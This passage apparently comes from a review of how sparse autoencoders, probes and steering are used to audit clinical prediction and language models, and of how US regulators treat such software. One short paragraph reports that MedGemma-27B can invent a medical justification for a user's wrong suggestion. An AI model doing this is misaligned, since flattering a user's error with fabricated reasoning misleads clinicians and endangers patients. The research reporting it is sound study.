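The part of the hidden state that the SAE misses can matter for predictions. Sainsbury and colleagues repeated their mortality predictions using SAE features instead of the original hidden states.

| Data in the input | SAE features | Dense representations | Event counts |
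|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On MIMIC-IV, switching from dense representations to SAE features nearly doubles the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 8.6% to 16.4%. The features do worse than even event counts, although they come from a network that processes the whole sequence. An auditor who studied only the features would be examining a less accurate predictor than the one the hospital might use. The loss of accuracy on eICU is small and could be due to chance. The INSPECT comparison, for predicting death within three years, includes only 41 deaths.

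When the input covers the full stay, SAE features reach an AUROC of 0.997 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.975 for dense representations, though leakage inflates both scores. The researchers mention removing the entry that records the death from the event counts, but not from the other inputs. If it remained there, one feature that detects it could account for most of the 0.997.

Another explanation they offer is that sparse features preserve distinct events but lose gradual differences in quantity. In support, they found that SAE features predicted length of stay much worse than dense representations did, explaining 13% of the variation on INSPECT compared with 67%. Keeping 128 features per event instead of 16 made the predictions worse than guessing the average. That is odd, since 128 features contain more information than 16. One possible reason is overfitting, which is easier with 3,072 inputs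 than with 384.

The loss matters for an audit, whatever the reason for it. A model's risk estimate may depend on many small differences, such as slightly low blood pressure together with a slightly raised heart rate. An SAE that keeps only the 16 strongest features per event could drop those differences.

### Features that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and different seeds can produce different features. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on INSPECT with three seeds and matched their features one to one, counting two as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Only 21% of the features at layer 6 recurred in all three runs. Even at layer 0, where features mostly detect single tokens, only 42% did. They did not publish such a count for MIMIC-IV, so the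 troponin feature might not reappear in a second run.

In the two-number example, if the SAE may keep two features instead of one, A and B together rebuild the state (3, 4) as well as C does alone. So one training run could produce separate features for troponin and white cells, and another could produce a single feature for the combination. Neither would be wrong, but an auditor would describe the model differently in each case.

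Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation in GPT-2, a small language model. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same set of directions in each run.

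Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. An auditor could therefore train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur. This loses little in GPT-2, because the unstable features mostly responded to rare fragments of words and punctuation. Discarding a rare feature is riskier with hospital records, because it could stand for a rare disease.

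Rare features may never appear in the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many SAEs could recover. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. TopK, the type that Sainsbury and colleagues used, did best with 43%, but it also recovered mostly common features. FlatASCEND's dictionary may therefore be incomplete despite its high explained variance, and it could miss a dangerous pattern that affects few patients.

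### Steering models that read brain recordings

*Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. The researchers used data from 3,036 people to fine-tune three models, SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, to separate normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.017, from starting values between about 0.94 and 0.95.

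This test is easier than the one on FlatASCEND. The SAE had to preserve only one distinction, which fine-tuning had already made prominent, and the researchers used the reconstructed activations rather than the sparse features.

They also tested whether they could change one concept without disturbing another. To make an abnormal recording look normal, they set the features most closely aligned with abnormality to their average values in normal recordings. They then used probes, trained beforehand and left unchanged, to measure how much information about abnormality and age remained.

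In the later layers of SleepFM, the researchers could remove information about either abnormality or age while largely preserving the other. In REVE, the probes could easily detect abnormality, but the researchers could not remove it any more selectively than by changing random features. In one layer of LaBraM, removing age also destroyed the information about abnormality. A model that mixes the two might rate a healthy older person's EEG as abnormal. That possibility gives an auditor a good reason to compare error rates across age groups, though the experiment doesn't show that such errors occur.

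The researchers also translated SleepFM's altered activations back into brain-wave frequencies. After they replaced the values of 164 features, the excess slow waves disappeared and the recording matched the normal range. This lets a neurologist see what the features represent, although some of the match is to be expected because the new values came from normal recordings.

This method needs a list of concepts in advance. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that it "verifies rather than discovers". An auditor could use it to check for confounding by age or medication, but not to find a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

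### Features that affect intensive care predictions

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that features influence predictions. The researchers studied five models that use 48 hours of intensive care data from MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV to predict death, readmission or a long stay. Their SAE ties each feature to a few variables and up to four time periods, so a feature can represent, for example, several hours of low blood pressure. A separate network then selects the features that matter most for each patient.

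When the researchers removed features in order of importance, predictions worsened steadily, and faster than when they removed features in random order. In four of the five models, replacing the measurements the method marked as important also changed predictions more than replacing those chosen by other explanation methods.

The features were fairly stable too. Matched features from separate training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77% of their variables. The similarity figure is an average, so it can't be compared directly with the 21% for FlatASCEND, which is the share of features above a cut-off. A dictionary trained on MIMIC-III worked nearly as well on later patients from MIMIC-IV, though both databases come from the same Boston hospital.

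A language model named the features, and four clinicians rated a sample of 30 names for plausibility, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians also tended to prefer explanations based on these features to those based on single measurements, but much of this advantage came from the names. In a further test without the names, the features no longer clearly beat single measurements.

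Some of the dictionary's order also comes from the SAE's design, because training penalised features that mixed variables from different organ systems. When Yeo and colleagues removed the grouping by organ system and the time periods, a measure of how well features stayed within one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the features identified the measurements behind a prediction about as well as before. A dictionary divided into heart, kidney and lung features therefore doesn't show that the model itself organises information by organ.

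### Claims that an audit can support now

For now, SAEs are most useful for suggesting what to test. After finding FlatASCEND's feature for high white-cell counts and antibiotics, for example, an auditor could delete antibiotic orders from patients' records and see whether the predicted risk changes. The result is valid even if no other SAE learns the same feature.

SAE features can also show that a model encodes a condition, but when the auditor already knows which condition to look for, a probe can usually show this with less work.

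To claim that a prediction depends on a feature, an auditor needs to show that ablating the feature changes the predicted risk. It would be reasonable to require a comparison with at least 100 random feature sets, so that a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and to repeat the test with several dictionaries. Yeo and colleagues come closest to this standard, but their results are limited to their own SAE design and data from one hospital.

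No SAE result can currently support the claim that a model has not learned something harmful. If an SAE trained on the 1990s pneumonia network had found no feature for asthma, the network could still have rated asthma patients as low risk.

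## Clinical language models that use formatting cues or leave knowledge unused

Researchers have also used SAE features to repair a model that processes clinical notes. These notes contain many cues unrelated to the patient's health, such as section headings, separators and standard paragraphs that staff paste into every note. If one ward has its own template and treats the sickest patients, a model can learn to predict death from the template.

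Mu and Chen (2026) propose a repair method called CAST in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*. They tested it on predicting whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, using the discharge note, the doctors' summary of the stay. The data were 49,832 notes from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, and about 1,830 (3.7%) belonged to patients who died in that period. The dataset excludes patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice, whose notes would have revealed the outcome.

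### Subtracting formatting features during training

CAST starts from an existing language model. Mu and Chen used ClinicalBERT, which processes up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and Clinical-Longformer, which processes up to 4,096. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the models' activations for 200,000 MIMIC notes.

Mu and Chen then gave a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages that activated each feature most. The model described the feature, assigned it a category and labelled it as related or unrelated to death. They ran this step three times and suppressed a feature only if it was classified in every run as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to death. About half of the features classified as artefacts in at least one run met this standard.

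Some of the suppressed features are for line breaks, semicolons between list items, and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. A working hospital's notes don't contain these placeholders, so a model that relied on them would lose that cue once deployed there.

CAST removes these features with the same subtraction as the delta mode that Sainsbury and colleagues used on FlatASCEND, applied at every token $t$:

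$$\tilde{\mathbf h}_t=\mathbf h_t-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\,\mathbf d_j$$

But they removed features from a finished model. Mu and Chen instead freeze the layers up to this point and train the later layers on the altered states, so those layers learn to predict death without these features.

After training, CAST estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If $s(x)$ is the log odds of death for note $x$, the contribution of feature $j$ is

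$$A_j(x)=\sum_t z_{t,j}\,\big\langle \nabla_t s(x),\,\mathbf d_j\big\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_t s(x)$ measures how the log odds respond to small changes in the hidden state at token $t$, and the inner product in angle brackets gives the response along the feature's direction. Suppose a feature is active at only one token, with an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the log odds. Its contribution is then 0.6, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

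Computing the exact contributions would require removing each of thousands of features in turn and rerunning the later layers each time. The formula is much faster but assumes that a feature's effect stays proportional to its activation as the activation falls to zero. Mu and Chen compared the formula with exact ablation on 30 notes, using about 180 features per note. The average rank correlation was 0.976, so the formula puts features in nearly the right order. Its estimates of effect size are less reliable, with an average relative error of 38%.

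### CAST compared with simpler training

The table shows AUROCs for ordinary fine-tuning, for fine-tuning after deleting the artefacts from the text, and for CAST with a standard TopK SAE. The layer is where CAST subtracts the features.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
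| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

CAST did best in three of the four comparisons. Deleting the artefacts worked almost as well in the first comparison, but in the others it was worse than leaving them in. Headings and line breaks may help a network interpret the words around them, and CAST keeps them available to the earlier layers.

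The three gains over ordinary fine-tuning are statistically significant, but Mu and Chen report only one training run per model, so part of the difference could be luck in training. None of the gains is significant when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the few patients who die.

Blocking the artefact features improved ClinicalBERT's predictions. In one control, blocking the same number of features labelled as related to death made the predictions worse, which suggests that the effect depends on which features are blocked.

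Mu and Chen also emphasise better calibration. In the best case, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 21 to 13 percentage points. That is still very large when only 3.7% of patients die, and a model that gave everyone a risk of 3.7% would have almost no gap. The gap is probably so large because training gave each death about 26 times the weight of a survival, which raises all the predicted risks. Recalibrating the finished model would probably correct this more simply than suppressing features.

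Nobody has tested CAST at another hospital. Mu and Chen ran the trained models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. These notes come from the same Boston hospital but from an earlier period, when it used different templates and a different record system. The two databases also overlap in time, so some patients may appear in both. If CAST removes cues that stop working when templates change, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning should grow on the older notes, but it grew in only one of the four comparisons. CAST may still make models more robust at other hospitals, but these results give little reason to expect it.

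### Labels that no clinician checked

No clinician verified the labels used to choose which features to suppress, as Mu and Chen acknowledge. Requiring three runs of the language model to agree removes occasional errors but not those it makes every time.

One suppressed feature responds to tick boxes of the form "( x ) yes - no". In Mu and Chen's example, the box records whether staff had considered some service for the patient, so the text contains information about the patient's care as well as formatting. If the service was palliative care, the answer would be a strong clue to survival.

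The opposite mistake also seems to have happened. Mu and Chen present one feature that raises the predicted risk as a worsening of chronic lung disease, but its printed example mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. This looks like the standard advice on when to call a doctor after an operation, which is boilerplate that CAST is supposed to suppress. Among the features they list for ClinicalBERT, the one that raises the predicted risk most responds to a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding.

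Many of the other important features make medical sense. Palliative care and metastatic cancer raise the predicted risk, and being able to walk independently lowers it. A clinician reviewing the list could quickly pick out the doubtful features, so the attribution scores may be more useful than the automatic suppression.

Suppression could affect some patient groups more than others. If a clinic that mostly serves one community has its own template, a feature for that template also carries information about who the patients are. Mu and Chen recommend comparing results between groups before any clinical use. An auditor could also change only the words for a patient's sex or ethnicity in a note and see whether ClinicalBERT's predicted risk changes.

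Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran a test of this kind on Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. They added racial or ethnic descriptions to 200 invented patient cases, 132 of which involved a medical hazard. The model detected 45% of the hazards for white patients, 48% for Black patients and 37% for Hispanic patients. Hundreds of its concepts responded differently by race, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. With only 132 hazards per group, the test could easily miss a real difference, so a hospital would want a larger test before dismissing the lower figure for Hispanic patients as chance.

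### Emergencies that a probe detects and the answer misses

A model can also encode information that its answer does not reflect. In a study focused on this problem, Basu and colleagues gave models 400 patient cases and asked which ones needed action, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases to be hazards.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, recommended urgent action in 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A probe trained on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does.

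That subtraction mixes sensitivity, which depends on a threshold, with AUROC, which does not. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, at 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's answers.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%.

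The probe's result may also overstate the model's medical knowledge. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| written by a doctor | 132 | 68 |
| real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that recognised only the doctor's writing style would have an AUROC of

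$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{132}{144}+\tfrac{188}{256}\right)\approx0.83$$

The probe on the earliest layer, where the network has processed little beyond the individual words, already reached 0.96. Training and testing a probe only on the doctor's cases would show how much of the probe's success comes from recognising danger. The model missed 27% of the hazards even with the better search, and that failure needs explaining, but the evidence does not show that the model had identified all of those hazards internally.

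### Attempts to correct the missed emergencies

Basu and colleagues then changed the models' activations to try to correct the missed hazards. They used only the doctor's cases for Steerling-8B and all 144 hazards for Qwen. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Model and method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
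| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling-8B worked no better than changing random ones. Oddly, the best setting was to switch the hazard concepts off. Nearly all of the model's concepts had activations close to zero, so they probably contribute little to its answers, despite their readable names.

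The SAE experiment is weak evidence against SAEs in general. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, so the dictionary was far from sparse. Neither doubling the hazard features nor changing random ones affected any result, so the intervention may not have worked as intended. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for the change.

For the last two rows, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, then added the resulting direction to the model's hidden state while it wrote its answer. At a high strength, this corrected 24% of the missed hazards and lost few of the ones the model had already detected. They computed the direction from the same cases, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. They also don't report how many harmless cases became false alarms, which matters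 because a model that recommended urgent care to everyone would correct every missed hazard and lose none.

### Multiple-choice triage

The format of a question can also determine whether a model answers it correctly. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared models' free-text and forced multiple-choice answers about an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right every time in free text and at most 24% of the time in multiple choice. Two Claude models showed no such difference.

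*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of these apparent failures inside three smaller models. The study used 60 cases with four possible answers, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, gave an acceptable answer in 55% of cases in multiple choice and 72% in free text. Gemma 3 12B did better in multiple choice, with 82% compared with 72% in free text.

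The small model often chose an appointment within a few weeks when the patient needed one within two days. Shuffling the letters assigned to the options raised its multiple-choice score to 70%, so the layout of the answers caused many of its errors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a case was an emergency. The table shows the AUROCs for the multiple-choice version, first from activations on the patient description, then from activations just before the model answers.

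| Model | On the patient's description | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 |

As expected, the results on the description were nearly the same in free text. These models process text from left to right, so their activations on the description cannot depend on later instructions.

In Qwen3-8B, the probe did little better than chance just before the answer, yet the model gave an acceptable answer in about three-quarters of cases. Information about urgency must therefore have reached the answer in a form the probe missed. The probe used features from a sparse autoencoder at one layer, which failed to reproduce about a third of the activations.

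The researchers also found features in Gemma 3 4B linked to the multiple-choice format. Removing or steering these features changed at most 2 of the 60 answers.

### The strength of medical evidence

Clinicians who use a language model to summarise research need to know whether a claim rests on several large trials or one small one. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on claims whose supporting evidence had one of four grades, from high to very low. Probes on the models' activations identified the correct grade for a median of 47% of claims. When asked directly, the models that gave usable answers were right for a median of 22%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

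The 47% is below the 49% that a program would score by always answering "low", which was the grade of 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. The probes' median AUROC of 0.72 is better evidence that they learned something. However, a simple classifier that used only the wording of the claims reached 0.79, and adding the model's activations to it did not help. Probes trained on claims from two grading systems did no better than chance on a third.

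The labels also partly explain the models' low scores. More than 95% of the graded claims came from an automatic database of trials, and their grades reflect how each trial's estimated risk of bias compared with that of others in the collection. That ranking cannot be inferred from the one-sentence claim a model receives. The probes also learned from thousands of labelled claims, while the models received at most eight examples. The study therefore shows that the models' stated grades are useless, but it doesn't show that the models contain a correct grade and fail to report it.

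### Cancer staging and rephrased questions

A change of wording can affect how a language model stages cancer, which records how far a tumour has spread and guides treatment. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) took cancer cases that doctors had checked, altered them in 355 systematic ways, and gave them to GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted staging accuracy by over 50%. The models also gave definite stages for cases that lacked the information needed for staging.

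The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens from MIMIC-IV notes to compare how the models encode text. In MedGemma, strongly active features identified the word itself, and weakly active ones carried its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread information more evenly. An auditor who looked only at MedGemma's most active features could therefore miss the difference between "cancer" in a diagnosis and "cancer" in a family history.

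Modi and colleagues also found that retrieved reference material affected the two models differently, and they recommend testing each model's safety separately. That advice is sound even if the encoding is not the cause, because the models also differ in size and training.

Models that answer questions about medical images have similar problems. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that six of them changed between 8% and 58% of their answers when the question was rephrased. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used internal features to guide further training of MedGemma-4B, which had changed 14.6% of its yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays when questions were rephrased.

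Consistency alone is a poor target, because a model that ignores the image and always answers "no" is perfectly consistent. *PSF-Med* found that models given only the text could be very consistent. An auditor should also swap in a different patient's X-ray and check that the answer changes when it should.

A misleading hint can have the same effect as a change of wording. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) report that MedGemma-27B can produce a made-up medical justification for a user's wrong suggestion. They found that this tendency was spread widely through the network, which suggests that removing one or two features would not eliminate it.

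### Steering along clinical concepts

The most encouraging evidence that encoded medical information affects answers comes from Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They studied 11 open models using MIMIC-IV discharge notes, which they grouped by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters of the ICD, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter $C$, they computed the direction

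$$\mathbf v_C=W_{\text{dec}}\left(\bar{\mathbf z}_{C}-\bar{\mathbf z}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf z}_C$ is the average of the SAE features over notes in the chapter and $\bar{\mathbf z}_{\text{other}}$ is the average over all other notes. For circulatory disease, the direction points from a typical note about something else towards a typical note about the heart or blood vessels.

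In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a chapter identified its notes with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. The researchers also counted how many of each chapter's ten best features were active on other text. On average, fewer than one was active on notes from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about subjects such as sport. Only two or three were active on the bare name of a diagnosis, so the features respond to more than disease names.

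Adding these directions to the activations of the Qwen models produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, a small gain for models that encode the categories so clearly. Each direction represents a whole branch of medicine, so it would not help a model distinguish a heart attack from heart failure.

### A probe as a separate alarm

Finding medical knowledge inside a model is therefore not evidence that the model will use it in its answers. To find out whether a triage model recognises overdoses, a hospital has to test the model's answers in the format and wording that staff will use.

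If a probe detects emergencies that the model's answers miss, a hospital could run it alongside the model to flag cases for a person to review, as Basu and colleagues suggest. Suppose 60 of 1,000 messages describe a hazard and the model misses 16 of them. A probe that flags 90% of hazards and 10% of harmless messages would catch about 14 of the 16, but staff would also have to check 94 false alarms.

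Such a probe is a new clinical prediction model, and it can learn shortcuts like any other. It may also do worse on the hazards the model misses, which are probably the harder ones. Tayebi Arasteh also proposes using probes to flag weakly supported claims, but a classifier that uses only the text does about as well and is simpler to run. For triage, a hospital would first need to test the probe on many more real emergencies, since only 12 of the study's 144 hazards came from real messages.

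## What regulators ask for, and where an audit would fit

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mainly check what clinical software is for and how well it performs. Some of their rules touch on what a model has learned, but none plainly requires a company to audit it. A hospital may therefore buy a triage model or a sepsis alarm without a regulator having checked what the model relies on.

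The first Epic sepsis model is a good test of these rules. It gave Michigan's doctors no useful warning before they began to act, and it probably relied partly on their orders. A set of rules would have protected hospitals if the evidence it requires had revealed both problems before the alarm was switched on.

### Software that American law exempts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

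- It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

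*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance revised in January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation, goes through examples, some of which closely resemble the models in earlier sections.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| alarm for sepsis or stroke | regulated device |
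| risk of death in hospital, from near-real-time measurements, to escalate care | regulated device |
| risk of hospitalisation for heart failure, from daily readings | regulated device |
| risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | regulated device |
| long-term cardiovascular risk, from blood pressure, smoking and similar data | no enforcement |
| risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | no enforcement |

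Models that take X-rays or photographs of skin lesions as input are always devices, because they analyse images. Whether a model that uses health records is a device depends largely on how often the measurements were taken. The FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, but not routine vital signs from separate visits. By that interpretation, a mortality model that processes 48 hours of intensive care data is a device, because it analyses a pattern.

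The last two rows of the table reflect a policy called enforcement discretion. Software that gives one specific output, such as a single diagnosis, goes beyond supporting a decision, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency added this policy in January, and National Law Review points out that the new guidance relaxes positions the FDA had defended only a year earlier. The FDA made the change without seeking public comment, according to a second National Law Review article.

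The revision also dropped urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition about supporting decisions. This makes little difference to a sepsis alarm, because the FDA still considers urgency when judging whether a clinician can review a recommendation. A doctor who has to act within minutes has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow its recommendation uncritically.

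Long-term risk models are regulated less strictly, but they can also learn the wrong things. Surgeons may offer a lung transplant to a 70-year-old only if she is otherwise unusually fit. A model trained on transplant recipients could then learn that age hardly matters, and underestimate the risk for a typical 70-year-old. The company that makes the model would not have to show the FDA that it had checked for this error.

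### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The condition about reviewing recommendations is the part of the guidance closest to an audit. The FDA (2026) recommends that companies identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and summarise the data and clinical studies behind it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values for each patient.

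One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and tells clinicians what it is for. The program still counts as a device, partly because clinicians can't see which inputs it uses or which key variables influenced a recommendation. They also can't tell whether the developer kept the training and test data separate.

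The FDA therefore accepts that a clinician needs to know what drives a model's output. But it requires companies to disclose this only if they want to avoid device regulation. A company that keeps the key variables secret must follow the device rules, and the guidance does not specify what evidence those rules require.

A list of inputs would have helped with the first Epic model, because a careful doctor might have asked why an alarm for undiagnosed sepsis used antibiotic orders. But the list would not have shown how strongly those orders affected the score. For an EHR foundation model with thousands of event types, a complete list would be nearly useless.

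Naming the key variables for each patient is more informative, but it is open to Rudin's objection that an explanation can misrepresent the model. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, which shows whether clinicians can understand the information but doesn't establish that the named variables determine the output.

### Evidence for regulated devices

The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI devices in the United States reach the market through a process called 510(k), according to 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment. In this process, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company may have to submit performance data, but the comparison with an older product does not by itself show what either product has learned. Two sepsis alarms that both react to antibiotic orders could look equivalent because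 they share that fault.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. The agency asks them to describe the model and its data, test it on independent data, report results for patient subgroups, and plan how to monitor it. Following this guidance would probably have exposed the Epic model's weak performance at new hospitals, but not necessarily the reason for it, because the FDA does not specifically ask for results from before clinicians act. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing this guidance one of its main priorities for fiscal year 2027.

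The FDA withdrew an older document, *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, on 7 January 2026, the day after revising its guidance on decision support, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The document divided clinical evidence into three parts: a scientifically valid link between the software's output and the patient's condition, correct processing of the input data, and useful results in the intended patients.

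The required link concerned the model's output, not what the model used to produce it. A sepsis score has a valid link with sepsis even if the model calculates it from a doctor's orders. Withdrawing the document therefore made it less clear what evidence is expected, but there was no audit requirement to remove. The FDA's reissued decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers to the withdrawn document.

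### Assessing generative AI like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, creates no new requirements and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. One law firm, in its Mondaq commentary *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, considers changes to the law almost certainly necessary.

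The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the paper would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a health risk score is at the least independent end of the scale, and software that prescribes drugs on its own is at the other. The severity of the consequences is important for risk scores because a pneumonia model that only displays a number can still cause a death if a doctor relies on it and sends the patient home.

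The proposed assessment borrows from how doctors qualify. It starts with laboratory-style benchmarking of the device, followed by what the FDA (2026) calls clinical confirmation. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists ten elements to benchmark, covering safety, clinical proficiency, generalisation and the behaviour of software that acts on its own. Clinical confirmation could take any of five forms, from a study of past records to a prospective study of new patients, though not every device would need a prospective study.

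The FDA reasons that examiners don't test a doctor on every situation she may meet. They assess her "underlying knowledge and reasoning" and then supervise her in practice. Assessing a model this way would be closer to an audit than reporting a single accuracy figure, but some language models fail in a way that doctors rarely do. They can explain how to treat an asthma emergency, yet fail when the question is multiple choice. A benchmark would need to vary the wording and format of its questions before a good score could be much evidence of how a model reasons.

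Shadow deployment, one form of clinical confirmation, is also called a silent trial. It could have revealed the Epic model's problem, but only if someone compared the times of the alarms with the times of doctors' orders. Suppose a silent trial includes 100 patients with sepsis, and the model flags 60 of them before they meet the formal criteria. The reported sensitivity would be 60%, which looks useful. But if doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 45 of those 60 before the alarm, it would have given them new information about only 15.

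The paper would not cover that model anyway, because a logistic regression is not generative AI. It is less clear whether it would cover EHR foundation models. FlatASCEND generates simulated futures for patients, so it plausibly counts as generative. A similar network that only supplies numbers to a logistic regression might not count, even though it could have learned the same mistakes.

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In 2026 the FDA granted Breakthrough status to two generative AI tools that draft reports on chest X-rays, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This status speeds up development and review but is not an approval. Earlier X-ray models easily learned to recognise hospitals, markers and scanners, so these tools would be natural candidates for tests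 with edited images.

### Comments on the FDA's proposals

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequences. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA not to regulate software that does not legally count as a device.

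The main groups disagreed in earlier consultations. In 2025 AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, 2025). MedTech Dive found that in another consultation, on how AI devices perform once in use, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

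These disputes are mainly about who should collect evidence and when. More reporting would help patients only if it includes the right information. A company could report an alarm's sensitivity every month for years without anyone learning that the alarms followed the doctors' orders.

### Disclosure by makers of record software

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers health record software that the government has certified. Since January 2025, it has required developers that supply predictive tools with this software to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each tool. These include the tool's purpose, how the developer chose the training data, how the tool was validated on data not used to develop it, and how the developer checks it for fairness.

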